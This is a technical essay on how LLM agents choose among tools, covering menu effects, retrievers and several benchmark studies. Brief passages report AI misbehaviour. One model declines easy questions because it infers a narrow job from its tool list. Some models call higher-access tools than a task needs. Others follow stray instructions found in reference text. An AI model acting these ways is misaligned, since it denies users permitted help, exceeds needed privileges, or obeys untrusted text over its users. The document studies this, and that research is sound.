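Even someone with stable tastes can have good reason to choose differently from a longer menu. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa imagined a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon when the choice is between salmon and steak. When he learns that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs, he orders steak. This violates contraction consistency even though his tastes are the same, because he has inferred from the longer menu that the kitchen is probably good enough to cook a steak properly.

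Rieskamp and colleagues offer a similar defence of the attraction effect. If a second laptop with a small display appears on the list, shoppers may infer that large displays are uncommon, and perhaps less desirable.

An agent can infer what kind of task it faces from a list of specialised tools in the same way. Suppose the request is "Find Jordan's latest results", and the menu contains `search_records` and `web_search`. Jordan might be a patient or an athlete. The model would call `search_records` 90 percent of the time if it knew Jordan was a patient, and 10 percent if it knew Jordan was an athlete. Suppose that, given only these two tools, it puts the chance that Jordan is a patient at 20 percent. It then calls `search_records` 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26 percent, of the time.

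If adding `order_blood_test` and `check_drug_interactions` to the menu raises the chance that the request is about a patient to 90 percent, the records tool's share rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent, even though neither added tool can find anyone's results. This is a large violation of regularity, although the odds between the two search tools stay the same for any given meaning of the request. A hospital using the agent would want it to choose this way.

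In Amartya Sen's example, which Rieskamp and colleagues also recount, a polite guest won't take the last apple from a basket but will take one if others remain. The other apples change whether taking one is polite, but reveal nothing about its quality. Something similar can happen with tools. Calling `delete_records` carries out the user's request if the menu has no approval tool, but if the menu also has `request_approval`, the same call skips a safeguard the developer provided. A careful agent might reasonably make the call less often in that case.

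A researcher can separate this kind of inference from distortion by supplying the information another way. In the Jordan example, the developer's instructions could include, in every condition, the facts that the assistant works on a hospital ward and that Jordan is a patient. The medical tools would then add no information about the request, so adding them should no longer change the odds between the two search tools. If the odds move as much as before, the inference about Jordan can't be the reason. For Sen's kind of case, the instructions could specify whether deletions need approval.

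Requests with a known right answer can also test whether a model draws sound inferences from the menu. If it does, lists that fit the real task should shift its calls towards the right tool, and extra tools that a researcher picked at random should not. A model whose calls shift just as much with the random tools is treating an arbitrary list as informative.

Equivalent tools give the clearest test of distortion, provided the request is unambiguous and the added tool doesn't change what calling the others would mean. Nothing the model could learn from the menu would then make one tool better than another. Exact copies need separate treatment because a model can harmlessly split its calls between two copies of an email tool, which changes each copy's odds against chat. Adding the copies' calls together before comparing menus removes that effect, and any remaining change in the odds of email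 against chat would be distortion.

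## The view that the model first shortlists and then chooses

The odds between two tools could change with the menu even if every tool has a fixed score, because some tools may drop out before the model compares them. On this view, choosing has two stages. One stage cuts the full set of tools, S, down to a shortlist, C, and the other picks a tool from C:

P(i | S) = sum, over every shortlist C that contains i, of P(C | S) × P(i | C)

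The model might carry out both stages itself, reading every definition but perhaps seriously considering only a few. Alternatively, a search program called a retriever may pick the tools that go into the prompt. In that case, S is the application's whole tool registry, and the shortlist is the menu the model receives.

### Choosing from what one notices

Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, assume that a chooser has a fixed ranking of the options but notices each one only with some probability, γ. The chooser picks the highest-ranked option among those noticed. An option therefore wins when the chooser notices it and misses everything better:

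P(i | S) = γ(i) × (product of 1 − γ(j) over all j in S that rank above i)

A chooser who notices nothing picks nothing, which for tools would be the no-call option.

Suppose a model ranks three weather tools in the order A, C, B, and shortlists A in 40 percent of runs, C in 50 percent and B in 90 percent. The table gives the resulting percentage of runs in which the model chooses each tool.

| Menu | A | B | C | No call |
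|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 40 | 54 | – | 6 |
| B, C | – | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| A, C | 40 | – | 30 | 30 |
| A, B, C | 40 | 27 | 30 | 3 |

Adding C to the menu of A and B halves B's share and leaves A's unchanged, because C ranks above B but below A. The ratio of A's calls to B's therefore changes, which violates IIA, even though the model always calls A over B when it shortlists both. Regularity holds, since adding a tool never raises another tool's share. In two-tool menus, the model calls A more often than C, C more often than B, and B more often than A. These choices form a cycle even though the underlying ranking is transitive.

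This theory differs from fixed scores in a way that researchers can test. With fixed scores, any two tools take calls from each other. Under Manzini and Mariotti's rule, only the higher-ranked of the two affects the other's share, so the pattern of effects reveals the ranking. The no-call runs then reveal how often the model notices each tool:

γ(A) = 1 − √(P(none | {A, B}) × P(none | {A, C}) / P(none | {B, C}))

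In the example this is 1 − √(0.06 × 0.30 / 0.05), or 0.4. The formula can give the wrong value for language models, because a model may shortlist every tool and still call none, for instance when the user first needs to supply a missing detail.

The theory also assumes that γ is the same in every menu. Manzini and Mariotti prove that if attention can depend on the menu in any way, the theory fits every possible set of choices and so predicts nothing. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (Kashaev and Aguiar, 2021) uses a weaker restriction that Cattaneo and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under this restriction, removing an option from the menu can't make any shortlist without that option less likely.

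With people, researchers have to infer the shortlist from the choices. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) does this for an experiment in which people chose among lotteries that took varying effort to consider. When less effort was needed, people were estimated to consider larger sets of lotteries. A similar experiment on tools could vary how much reasoning a model may do before it calls one. But when a retriever makes the shortlist, the developer can record it directly.

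### How a tool that gets no calls can change the choice

Suppose a customer asks an agent to refund an order, and a retriever shows the model the five tools whose descriptions best match the request. The right tool, `issue_refund`, ranks fifth, behind `get_refund_status`, `get_refund_policy`, `list_refunds` and `request_return`. `issue_refund` has a strength of 95, while the other four tools and the no-call option each have a strength of 1. The model therefore issues the refund in 95 percent of runs.

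A developer now adds `get_refund_status_v2`, a near-duplicate whose description marks it as a test version. It matches the request as well as the original and ranks second, so `issue_refund` falls to sixth and drops off the shortlist. The model almost never calls the test version. The three other refund tools still on the shortlist, `request_return`, and the no-call option each get about 20 percent.

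IIA holds within every shortlist, because each tool's strength is the same wherever the tool appears. It fails over the whole registry, where the odds of `issue_refund` against `request_return` fall from 95:1 to zero. Regularity fails too, since the probability of choosing `request_return` rises from 1 percent to 20 percent after the registry grows. Manzini and Mariotti's rule can't produce this increase, because in their model noticing one option never prevents the chooser from noticing another. The weaker condition that Kashaev and Aguiar use does allow it, provided the retriever scores each tool separately.

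The model would choose the same way from any given list of five, and comparison with the test version has not changed how it rates any tool. Someone who recorded only the registry and the calls might still mistake this for the attraction effect.

### Retrievers

Lexical retrievers match words. BM25, a standard formula for this, scores a tool by the words it shares with the request and gives rarer words more weight. Embedding retrievers turn the request and each description into lists of numbers and rank tools by how close the lists are, so they can match a description that uses different words. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on MetaTool, a benchmark in which a tool relevant to a question about time dilation may have a name like `reflect_notes`. BM25 ranked the right tool first for 33 percent of requests, and an embedding retriever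 for 60 percent.

Laboratories now offer retrieval as a feature. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's Tool Search Tool as supplying tool definitions only on demand. One motive is to save tokens. *The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which the definitions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens before the user had asked for anything. In some systems, such as MCP-Zero, the model writes its own search query, so its wording also affects which tools reach the menu.

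A tool can match a request well and still be useless at the current step. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) gives the example request "Move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM". The tool `update_event` is relevant, but it needs an event's identification number, which only `search_events` can supply. The paper's method, causal minimal tool filtering, gives every tool a contract that lists what it needs (its preconditions) and what it produces (its effects). A program then finds the shortest chain of tools from the information the agent already has to the goal, and shows the model only the first tool in that chain. For the dentist request, the model sees only `search_events` at first, and only `update_event` after that call.

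Babu and Iyer tested this filter on 102 tasks with 100 tools and four models. They found that it matched the success of the best alternative that used the same contracts, and used about 90 percent fewer tokens than showing every tool.

### ToolMenuBench

Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolMenuBench*, ran a larger comparison of filters, with seven models and 26,460 runs. The tasks involve calendars, email, files and contacts, and most take several steps. Registries have 25, 100 or 250 tools, and the extra tools are distractors of six kinds, including near-duplicates, tools that are useful only later, and tools from unrelated fields. All tools are simulated. In the main test, which mixes the kinds of distractor, each filter had 630 runs:

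| Filter | Tasks completed (%) | Tools shown per step | Wrong calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all tools) | 32.1 | 125.00 | 2.78 |
| Five best keyword matches | 22.1 | 4.80 | 2.56 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 22.4 | 9.54 | 2.59 |
| Tools whose preconditions hold | 24.0 | 25.95 | 3.40 |
| Tools on any path to the goal | 24.0 | 26.24 | 3.40 |
| Causal minimal filtering | 85.7 | 0.99 | 0.53 |

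The rise from 32.1 to 85.7 percent is weak evidence of how models choose among tools, because the best filter leaves them almost nothing to choose. Babu and Iyer wrote the contracts by hand, and the simulated environment follows the same contracts when it updates the task's state. A program that called whatever the filter showed would pick a suitable tool at nearly every step. The model only has to fill in the inputs and avoid stopping early.

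With this filter, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nova 2 Lite completed every task, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 62.2 percent and Nova 2 Pro 67.8 percent. The filter left about one tool on the menu, so these failures can hardly come from confusing one visible tool with another. The filter also usually removes near-duplicates before the model sees the list, so its 90.6 percent success against them doesn't show that models can tell them apart.

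The other filters give more insight into menu effects. Babu and Iyer rightly conclude from the keyword results that a short list isn't enough. But a keyword list depends on the request, not on the progress of the task, so it may omit the tool needed next. The main results don't show how often this happened.

That explanation shouldn't apply to the filter that shows every tool whose preconditions hold. If the contracts are accurate, its list always includes the right next tool, and it removes about four fifths of the others. Under regularity, removing tools can't lower the right tool's share of calls, yet the models completed fewer tasks than with no filter. The gap of 8.1 points would be about three standard errors if the runs were independent, but they aren't entirely, because the same tasks recur. This hints at a real menu effect, but it isn't a clean test, because completing a task depends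 on a series of choices and on what happens after each mistake.

### How many tools to show

A retriever is more likely to include the right tool if it returns a longer list, but so is a random draw. Repantis and colleagues therefore score retrievers with a chance-corrected measure they call Bits-over-Random:

bits = log₂(share of lists that include a suitable tool / share expected from random lists of the same length)

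If one tool in 100 is right, a random list of five includes it 5 percent of the time. A retriever whose list of five includes it 80 percent of the time does so 16 times as often, a gain of 4 bits (log₂ 16).

In *The 99% Success Paradox*, Repantis and colleagues apply this measure to a registry of 58 tools, four of which suit the task. A perfect retriever can score about 1.7 bits with a list of five tools, 0.28 with 20, and zero with all 58. They call the last case a collapse and link it to wrong tool choices by agents. But a list of all 58 tools scores zero by definition, because a random draw of 58 would give the same list. The measure evaluates only the retriever, so the score would still be zero if the model called the right tool every time.

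Their evidence that long lists hurt comes from document retrieval. When they raised the number of retrieved documents from 10 to 100, a language model's accuracy on a classification task fell from 66 to 50 percent with one retriever and from 68 to 58 percent with another. Each figure is based on 50 questions and has a standard error of about 7 points. They leave testing on agents with tools to future work.

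*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* includes such a test. Repantis and colleagues trained a small program to decide, for each request, how many of the retriever's top-ranked tools to include. The program's reward was higher when the right tool was in a short list than when it was in a long one. They gave the resulting lists to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to select exactly one tool, and compared them with lists of fixed length. The test used 120 requests and 370 tools, ranked by BM25. Figures other than length are percentages.

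| List | Right tool on the list | Model picks it when listed | Right overall | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 76.9 | 93.1 | 71.7 | 2.2 |
| Always five | 84.2 | 87.1 | 73.3 | 5 |
| Always one | 65.0 | 100 | 65.0 | 1 |

The first two columns of figures correspond to the two stages of choice, and multiplying their values gives the third column. Claude picked the right tool more reliably from the adaptive lists, but the lists of five included it more often and did slightly better overall.

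The gap between 93.1 and 87.1 percent probably overstates the harm from longer lists, because the two figures cover different requests. The lists of five include the right tool on some harder requests where the adaptive lists miss it. A fairer comparison uses the 78 requests for which BM25 ranked the right tool first, so every list included it. On these requests, Claude picked the right tool 100 percent of the time from a list of one, 96.2 percent from the adaptive lists and 94.9 percent from lists of five. Fixed scores can easily explain a drop this small.

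Some of the errors may be choices between equivalent tools. The registry contains both `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`, and the benchmark counts only one tool as correct for each request. This matters most where BM25 ranked the correct tool between second and fifth, since a near-duplicate may have ranked above it. On those 23 requests, Claude picked the correct tool from lists of five only 60.9 percent of the time.

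The best shortlist length also depends on the retriever. On MetaTool, with 100 candidates for each request, the adaptive program showed about two tools when an embedding model ranked them. With BM25, whose rankings were much worse, it showed 81.

### Learning the shortlist from past calls

Matching descriptions works poorly in long tasks, where the conversation mentions many things and only one of them concerns the next step. TRACER, the retriever that Kher and colleagues built at Microsoft, learns from records of successful runs instead. It stores them as a tree in which each branch is a sequence of tool calls from one turn of a conversation. At each step, it finds the agent's calls so far in the tree and looks up which tools came next. It ranks those tools by how often they came next and by how closely the current conversation resembles the ones in which they did. The model then chooses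 from the top of the ranking.

Kher and colleagues mostly evaluated single steps. After each choice, they replaced the model's call with the recorded correct one so that a mistake couldn't affect later steps. The next table gives the percentage of steps on which the model chose the recorded tool. For banking, TRACER used a variant that adds three general-purpose tools to every list of five.

| Model | Retail and telecom: all 128 tools | TRACER's five | Banking: all 103 tools | TRACER's five plus three |
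|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.2 | 61.9 | 55.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54.5 | 58.5 | 49.3 | 53.4 |
| Grok-4 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 58.6 | 56.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 61.2 | 64.5 | 48.0 | 51.0 |

Across six test environments, filtering beat the full registry in 21 of 24 pairings of model and environment. The exceptions were Grok-4 on retail and telecom, where the gap was negligible, and GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 on banking. In banking, those two models were the most accurate with the full registry, and the two weaker models gained from filtering. This pattern didn't hold in retail and telecom, where Mistral was the most accurate model with the full registry and still gained from filtering. Without the three general-purpose tools, the full registry beat filtering in banking for all four models.

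GPT-5.4's losses in banking depended on the kind of tool. With lists of ten plus the general-purpose tools, its accuracy rose from 14.8 to 24.6 percent on steps where it had to unlock a restricted tool before using it, but fell from 72.1 to 38.6 percent on steps where it had to read a record. These lookups can come at almost any point in a conversation, so past sequences are poor predictors of when the model will need them.

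The case for filtering weakens further when mistakes carry over. Kher and colleagues had GPT-5.4 complete whole turns on the retail and telecom tasks, with three registry sizes and four list lengths. The full registry did better than the filtered lists in 8 of the 12 comparisons. With the largest registry, TRACER matched the full registry only when its lists had 30 tools (58.3 percent of tasks against 58.2). Filtering that same registry raised the smaller GPT-5.4-mini's score by 13.7 to 15.2 points.

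Part of the reason is that an agent's own mistakes lead to sequences that don't appear in the records. With the largest registry, the sequence was missing on 12.7 percent of GPT-5.4's steps in the single-step test and on 36.7 percent when it worked alone. TRACER then falls back on matching descriptions, which was 27.7 percent accurate in the single-step test with lists of five. Kher and colleagues estimate that showing the full registry would raise accuracy on such steps by 38 points on average.

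The scoring may also favour TRACER in the single-step test. A different but equally valid order of calls usually counts as wrong, and TRACER learns the most common order in the records. Some of its advantage could therefore come from steering the model towards that order without making it better at the task. The whole-turn results are more convincing because they don't depend on matching the recorded order, and for GPT-5.4 they show little gain beyond lower token use.

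### Whether filtering removes menu effects

Filtering can stop one tool from distracting the model from another. On 315 retail steps that needed one of five specialised tools, such as `add_gift_message`, GPT-5.4 called the general-purpose `get_order_details` 36.4 percent of the time when it could see the whole registry. This fell to 16.4 percent with TRACER's lists of five tools.

The filter can add menu effects of its own, depending on how it selects tools. A filter that tests each tool separately, such as one that shows every tool whose preconditions hold, never hides a tool because another was registered. If the model's scores are also fixed, the new tool doesn't change the odds of choosing one of the other visible tools over another. When a filter can show only a limited number of tools, a new tool can displace another, as in the refund example. BM25 adds a further dependence between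 tools, because it gives a word less weight when more descriptions contain it. Registering ten more email tools, for example, makes "email" count for less in every tool's score.

Causal minimal filtering is even more sensitive to the registry. If a developer adds a tool that finds and moves an appointment in a single call, the shortest chain has one step, and `search_events`, previously the only tool on the menu, no longer appears. When two tools lead to the same state, the algorithm that Babu and Iyer published keeps only the one listed first in the registry. That tool then gets every call, which is the strongest possible order effect and is caused entirely by the filter, not the model.

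Filtering mostly moves menu effects into the retriever. *BiasBusters*, a 2025 study, proposes filtering for suitable tools and then picking one at random, but this doesn't remove menu effects entirely. If the shortlist has three email tools and one chat tool, a random pick sends 75 percent of messages by email. Moving the effects into the retriever still makes them easier to check, because a retriever is usually much cheaper to run than the agent. Whenever somebody registers a tool, a developer can rerun the retriever on thousands of past requests and see which tools have dropped off the shortlists.

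A model's calls are evidence of how it compares two tools only when both were on its menu. A tool that the retriever never shows gets no calls, however highly the model would rate it. Keeping only the runs in which both tools appeared helps, but those runs may be unrepresentative, because a retriever shows a given pair together more often for some kinds of request than for others. A researcher who wants to measure the model's own preferences should switch the retriever off and choose the menus at random.

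## The view that menu effects are mistakes which stronger models stop making

When a distractor draws calls away from the right tool, the model may have misread the definitions. Each definition specifies what its tool does, so a model that reads them all correctly will call the right tool whatever else is on the menu. On this view, menu effects come from careless reading and should fade as models improve.

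Suppose a model calls the right tool at least 99 percent of the time from every menu that contains it. No other option can then receive more than 1 percent of calls, and the right tool's share can't vary by more than one percentage point, so violations of regularity can't exceed one percentage point. The same accuracy doesn't limit violations of IIA, because the odds of the right tool against a distractor could be 99 to 1 in one menu and 999 to 1 in another. Better reading would therefore bring the model close to satisfying regularity, but the odds could still depend on the menu.

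### Tools with one planted flaw

In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) tested directly for careless reading. They made six flawed copies, which they call canaries, of each of 12 working tools for weather, mathematics, files, search and databases. Each canary has one specific flaw, whereas some of Babu and Iyer's distractors were merely premature or risky.

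The table gives the percentage of tasks on which models called each kind of canary when it was present. Six of the models are hosted, two each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other two are small open models.

| Kind of canary | Flaw | Hosted models (mean) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability mirage | Boasts of powers the task doesn't need | 21.6 | 19.7 | 28.4 |
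| Prerequisite blindness | Needs authentication but doesn't mention it | 9.4 | 20.9 | 18.1 |
| Granularity trap | Works for one case only, such as one city | 2.7 | 10.6 | 2.4 |
| Semantic decoy | Returns old, stored data | 2.1 | 14.4 | 11.7 |
| Temporal decoy | Has an outdated date or version | 0.9 | 25.5 | 16.7 |
| Parameter trap | Requires an access key the agent lacks | 0.8 | 24.5 | 29.2 |

Each model attempted 120 tasks under three conditions: with no canaries, with the kinds of canary assigned to that task, and with all six kinds. Each condition used three tool orders, for a total of 8,640 runs across all models. The main measure, susceptibility, is the share of a run's tool calls that go to canaries, averaged over runs. The next table also gives the number of runs, out of 360, in which the model called at least one canary.

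| Model | Tier | Susceptibility, assigned kinds | Susceptibility, all six | Runs with a canary call, assigned kinds | Runs with a canary call, all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | frontier | 0.010 | 0.004 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | middle | 0.034 | 0.018 | 34 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | middle | 0.041 | 0.013 | 25 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | frontier | 0.049 | 0.077 | 41 | 45 |
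| GPT-5.2 | frontier | 0.178 | 0.118 | 110 | 69 |
| Qwen3-8B | small | 0.291 | 0.715 | 144 | 293 |
| GPT-4.1 | middle | 0.311 | 0.244 | 155 | 128 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | small | 0.378 | 0.167 | 162 | 62 |

With the assigned canaries, Llama 3.1 8B was about 36 times as susceptible as Claude Opus 4.8. This trend fits the view, but there are large exceptions. GPT-5.2, a frontier model, was five times as susceptible as the mid-tier Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-4.1 did no better than Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run locally. How a developer trains its models may matter more than their tier, though two models from each developer are too few to separate the effects of training and tier.

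The results for each kind of canary are more informative than the ranking. Hosted models almost never called a tool that required a key they didn't have, while the small models did so on about a quarter of tasks. But for the capability mirage, the hosted average lies between the figures for the two small models. GPT-4.1 called the mirage on 57.9 percent of the tasks that had one, and the other five hosted models averaged about 14 percent.

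Calling a mirage may not be a reading error. Asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called `advanced_convert_units` instead of `convert_units`. The standard wording for these canaries included the phrase "research-grade accuracy", which gives a reader no reason to expect the conversion to fail. Anand and Chattaraj count the call as a mistake because the task doesn't need the extra power. But if a model believed both contracts, it would have two tools that could do the job, and its choice would look more like a preference. Careful reading also can't reveal an authentication requirement that the contract omits, although a name like `private_read_file` is a hint. So the two kinds of canary that hosted models still call are the ones whose contracts give the least warning. That supports the claim that stronger models read contracts better, but better reading alone may not remove the remaining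 errors.

Strong models might also have learned to avoid stock phrases without understanding them. To check this, Anand and Chattaraj softened the wording of three kinds of canary and ran the assigned condition again. The average for the three frontier models barely changed, from 0.079 to 0.075, which counts against that explanation. GPT-4.1 called the mirage on 49.2 percent of tasks, down from 57.9 percent, when the tool's description promised only "extended precision", so the original boast had made the model more likely to call it. A boast makes a tool both more tempting and easier to recognise as a trap, and the test can't fully separate these effects.

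Canaries also made some models worse at their tasks, as graded by a language model from another developer. With the assigned kinds of canary, GPT-5.2's task completion rate was 11 points lower than without canaries, and Llama's was 10 points lower. With all six kinds, Llama's rate was 29 points lower and Qwen's was 48 points lower. Neither Claude model's completion rate changed measurably.

After calling a canary, Opus recovered by calling a correct tool 82 percent of the time, and Llama did so 18 percent of the time. Runs that recovered succeeded 52 percent of the time, against 16 percent for those that didn't. Anand and Chattaraj attribute the higher success rate to recovery, but the models that recover most often are also the most capable, so the comparison overstates what recovery itself contributes.

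### When more wrong tools led to fewer wrong calls

Susceptibility fell in six of the eight models when all six kinds of canary were present. For GPT-5.2 it fell from 0.178 to 0.118, so the real tools' share of calls rose from 82.2 to 88.2 percent. Anand and Chattaraj write that susceptibility did not rise for any hosted model, but their figures show a rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

If these shares are choice probabilities, the rise violates regularity, because the larger menu is the smaller one with canaries added. Chance is an unlikely explanation. The number of GPT-5.2 runs with a canary call fell from 110 to 69, a drop of 3.6 standard errors if the runs are independent and about 2 if the three runs of each task always agree.

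But regularity applies to a single choice, and these shares are calculated over whole runs. Suppose a model's first call goes to a canary in half its runs, whichever menu it sees, and all its later calls go to real tools. If its runs last two calls with the smaller menu and four with the larger one, susceptibility falls from 0.25 to 0.125 with no change in any choice probability. Counting runs with any canary call has the opposite problem, because a model that makes fewer calls has fewer chances to call a canary. This is probably why Llama's count fell from 162 to 62, since with all six kinds it made few calls and completed only 4 percent of its tasks. GPT-5.2 completed slightly more tasks with the larger menu (66 percent against 64), so it had not stopped attempting tasks as Llama seems to have done.

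Later calls also depend on earlier results. A model that has just received an authentication error faces a different choice from one that has received a forecast, even if the menu is the same. A proper test would compare only the first call of each run, and Anand and Chattaraj have released the logs needed to do this.

They suggest that capable models read descriptions more carefully when more kinds of canary are present. The attraction effect could also explain the result. A copy of `get_weather` that demands an access key is plainly worse than `get_weather`, but not plainly worse than a mirage described as more powerful. Adding the copy could therefore make the real tool look better against the mirage, just as adding a poor beer helped the beer that was plainly better than it. On either explanation, the menu made the choice more accurate, so not every menu effect is a mistake.

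### Other tests of capability

Larger tests mostly show distractor errors becoming rarer. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks with real MCP servers and an average of 11 distractors per menu. An automated diagnosis assigned each failure a main cause. Choosing the wrong tool was the main cause of 11.7 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's failures and 1.7 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's. Multiplying each model's share by its failure rate gives the percentage of all tasks that failed mainly for this reason: 5.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 2.9 for GPT-5.4, 1.6 for Meta's Muse Spark, which had the highest overall score, and 0.4 for Opus 4.7. Wrong calls must be more common than these figures indicate, because the figures leave out tasks on which the model recovered.

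In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) preregistered the prediction that look-alike tools would lead models to call the right tool on the wrong server at least 15 points more often than random distractors would. The difference was 0.6 points for both GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and task success didn't clearly change.

Similar tools did lower accuracy in *Mem2ActBench* (2026), from 94.5 percent with the right tool alone to 69.75 percent with four similar distractors. Four random distractors lowered it only to 93.5 percent. This would be expected if models can rule out unrelated tools with little processing but need more to rule out similar ones. Fixed scores can also explain the result if similar tools have higher scores than random ones.

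The clearest exception to the trend involves questions that need no tool. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun, with and without a related but useless tool. Adding the tool cut accuracy from 98.2 to 63.5 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.8 to 65.6 percent, while the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B fell from 95.8 to 94.6 percent.

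Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score fell from 99.4 to 23.4 percent, although it called the tool in only 7.8 percent of runs. It therefore failed without calling anything in at least 68 percent of runs, up from under 1 percent before. If failing to answer counts as an option, this is a large violation of regularity. The model often responded that it could help only with the tool's subject, so it seems to have inferred the limits of its job from the menu. Adding one sentence about scope to the instructions raised its score to 64.4 percent, as expected if a mistaken inference had caused much of the loss.

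Larger models don't always resist other distractions better either. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested whether models ignore stray instructions in reference text. Among Qwen3 models without reasoning, the pass rate fell from 66 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 38 percent at 235 billion. The distractors were sentences rather than tools, but a model that is more likely to follow instructions might also be more likely to use whatever tools it has. *PluginEval* (2026) measured unnecessary call rates of 33.2 percent for GPT-5.4 and 29.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

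*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports a related test that covers models newer than any in the canary study. Eleven models chose between two tools with long records of reliability. The previous run had used the better tool and failed by chance, and the model had written itself a lesson from that failure. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never switched to the worse tool. Qwen 3.8 Max switched in 39.1 percent of runs, compared with 4.3 percent when it read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson. Every menu held the same two tools, so the result doesn't bear on IIA or regularity. It does show that only some of the newest models stick to the evidence about a tool under mild pressure to abandon it.

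### Where there is no mistake to remove

Even a model that understands tool descriptions perfectly has to choose between two equivalent tools. Training it to complete tasks gives it no reason to prefer either one, or to keep the odds between them constant when the menu changes, because both earn the same reward. Li and colleagues found preferences of this kind, for the tool listed first, in capable models.

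In a small but direct comparison, *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini made fewer errors than the smaller GPT-5.4-nano but was swayed about as much by praise when no error was possible. When both tools could do the job, adding praise to a tool's description raised its share by 44 points for nano and 43 for mini. When the praised tool's numeric limit was too low for the task, nano still chose it in 51 percent of trials and mini in 21 percent.

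Some choices are hard to classify as either errors or preferences. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) gave models six tools that could all complete the task, three of which had more access than it needed. The other three, the ordinary tools, each failed once before working. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called a high-access tool before trying all the ordinary ones in 1.5 percent of scenarios, and Qwen3.5-397B, a very large model, did so in 38.4 percent. A security team would call this a mistake, but the request alone doesn't make it one. Labelling each tool with its level of access reduced such calls by up to half, while equally long labels about response times didn't reduce them. The models needed to know more about the tools, and a developer who also wants them to prefer the least powerful one has to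 say so.

Some menu effects could grow stronger as models get better at reading the list of tools. A model that draws sound conclusions from the other tools on the list, as in the hospital agent example, will violate regularity more often than one that ignores them.

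## Does adding one tool change the odds between the others?

A simple experiment would help distinguish the four views of tool choice. The experimenter offers a model tools A and B many times, measures the odds of A against B, then adds a tool C and measures those odds again. If each tool has a fixed score, the odds stay the same whatever C is. If similar tools compete with each other, a near-duplicate of B should take calls mainly from B, which raises the odds of A against B. If menu effects are only misreadings, adding an unrelated C should not change a capable model's odds.

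Nobody appears to have published a test of whether adding a tool changes the odds between the others when a general-purpose model makes tool calls. In the closest large test, which used a commercial classifier, every kind of added option changed the odds between the existing ones, including options the classifier almost never chose.

### Measuring the change

Researchers usually work with the log-odds, L = ln(P(A) / P(B)), and express changes in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. A rise of 0.2 nats multiplies the odds by 1.22, a rise of 0.69 doubles them, and a rise of 1 multiplies them by 2.7. Under IIA, L is the same with and without C.

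Averaging L over the lists AB and BA cancels any constant advantage of coming first. C's position can also matter, so a full test includes lists with C in every position.

The analyst then corrects for noise using repeated runs of each menu. Suppose adding C changes L by 0.30, while two runs of the larger menu differ by 0.20 and two runs of the smaller one by 0.16. The squared change is 0.090, and subtracting half the sum of the squared differences between runs, 0.033, leaves 0.057. This figure is unreliable for a single request and can even be negative, so the analyst averages it over many requests and takes the square root. The result is the root-mean-square (RMS) shift, which gives the typical size of the change regardless of direction.

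### Adding one option to Jev's list

Rajput and colleagues applied this procedure to Jev, a hosted model that receives a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They fixed their hypotheses, test items and analysis code before the first measurement. The study took 299,463 calls and cost less than seven dollars.

The items were customer messages to banks, requests to a general assistant, and news articles as a control. For each item, A was the right label and B was the wrong label that Jev had favoured most in a separate run. The analysis of shifts covers the 647 of 2,500 items on which both labels had received at least 5 percent.

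Each item got five kinds of added option. The table gives the shifts, in nats, for the two main data sets. A positive average means the odds moved towards the right label.

| Added option (C) | RMS shift, banking | RMS shift, assistant | Average shift, C last | Average shift, C first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated topic | 0.20 | 0.23 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
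| Label similar to the right one | 0.31 | 0.26 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| Label similar to the wrong one | 0.32 | 0.24 | +0.10 | +0.18 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong one | 0.52 | 0.43 | +0.36 | +0.57 |

The RMS shifts are given after subtracting run-to-run noise, which was 0.15 to 0.17 nats in these comparisons. All ten shifts were statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The unrelated topic is the most telling case because it typically changed the odds between the two labels by a factor of about 1.2, even though it received at most 0.1 percent of the probability.

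Rounding could distort these results, because Jev reports probabilities in steps of 0.01. When B has 5 percent, one step up changes the log-odds by about 0.17 nats, nearly as much as the whole effect. On the 677 items where B had at least 10 percent in both baseline calls, a step changes the log-odds only about half as much. The shifts on those items were still 0.21 to 0.30 nats for everything except the paraphrase.

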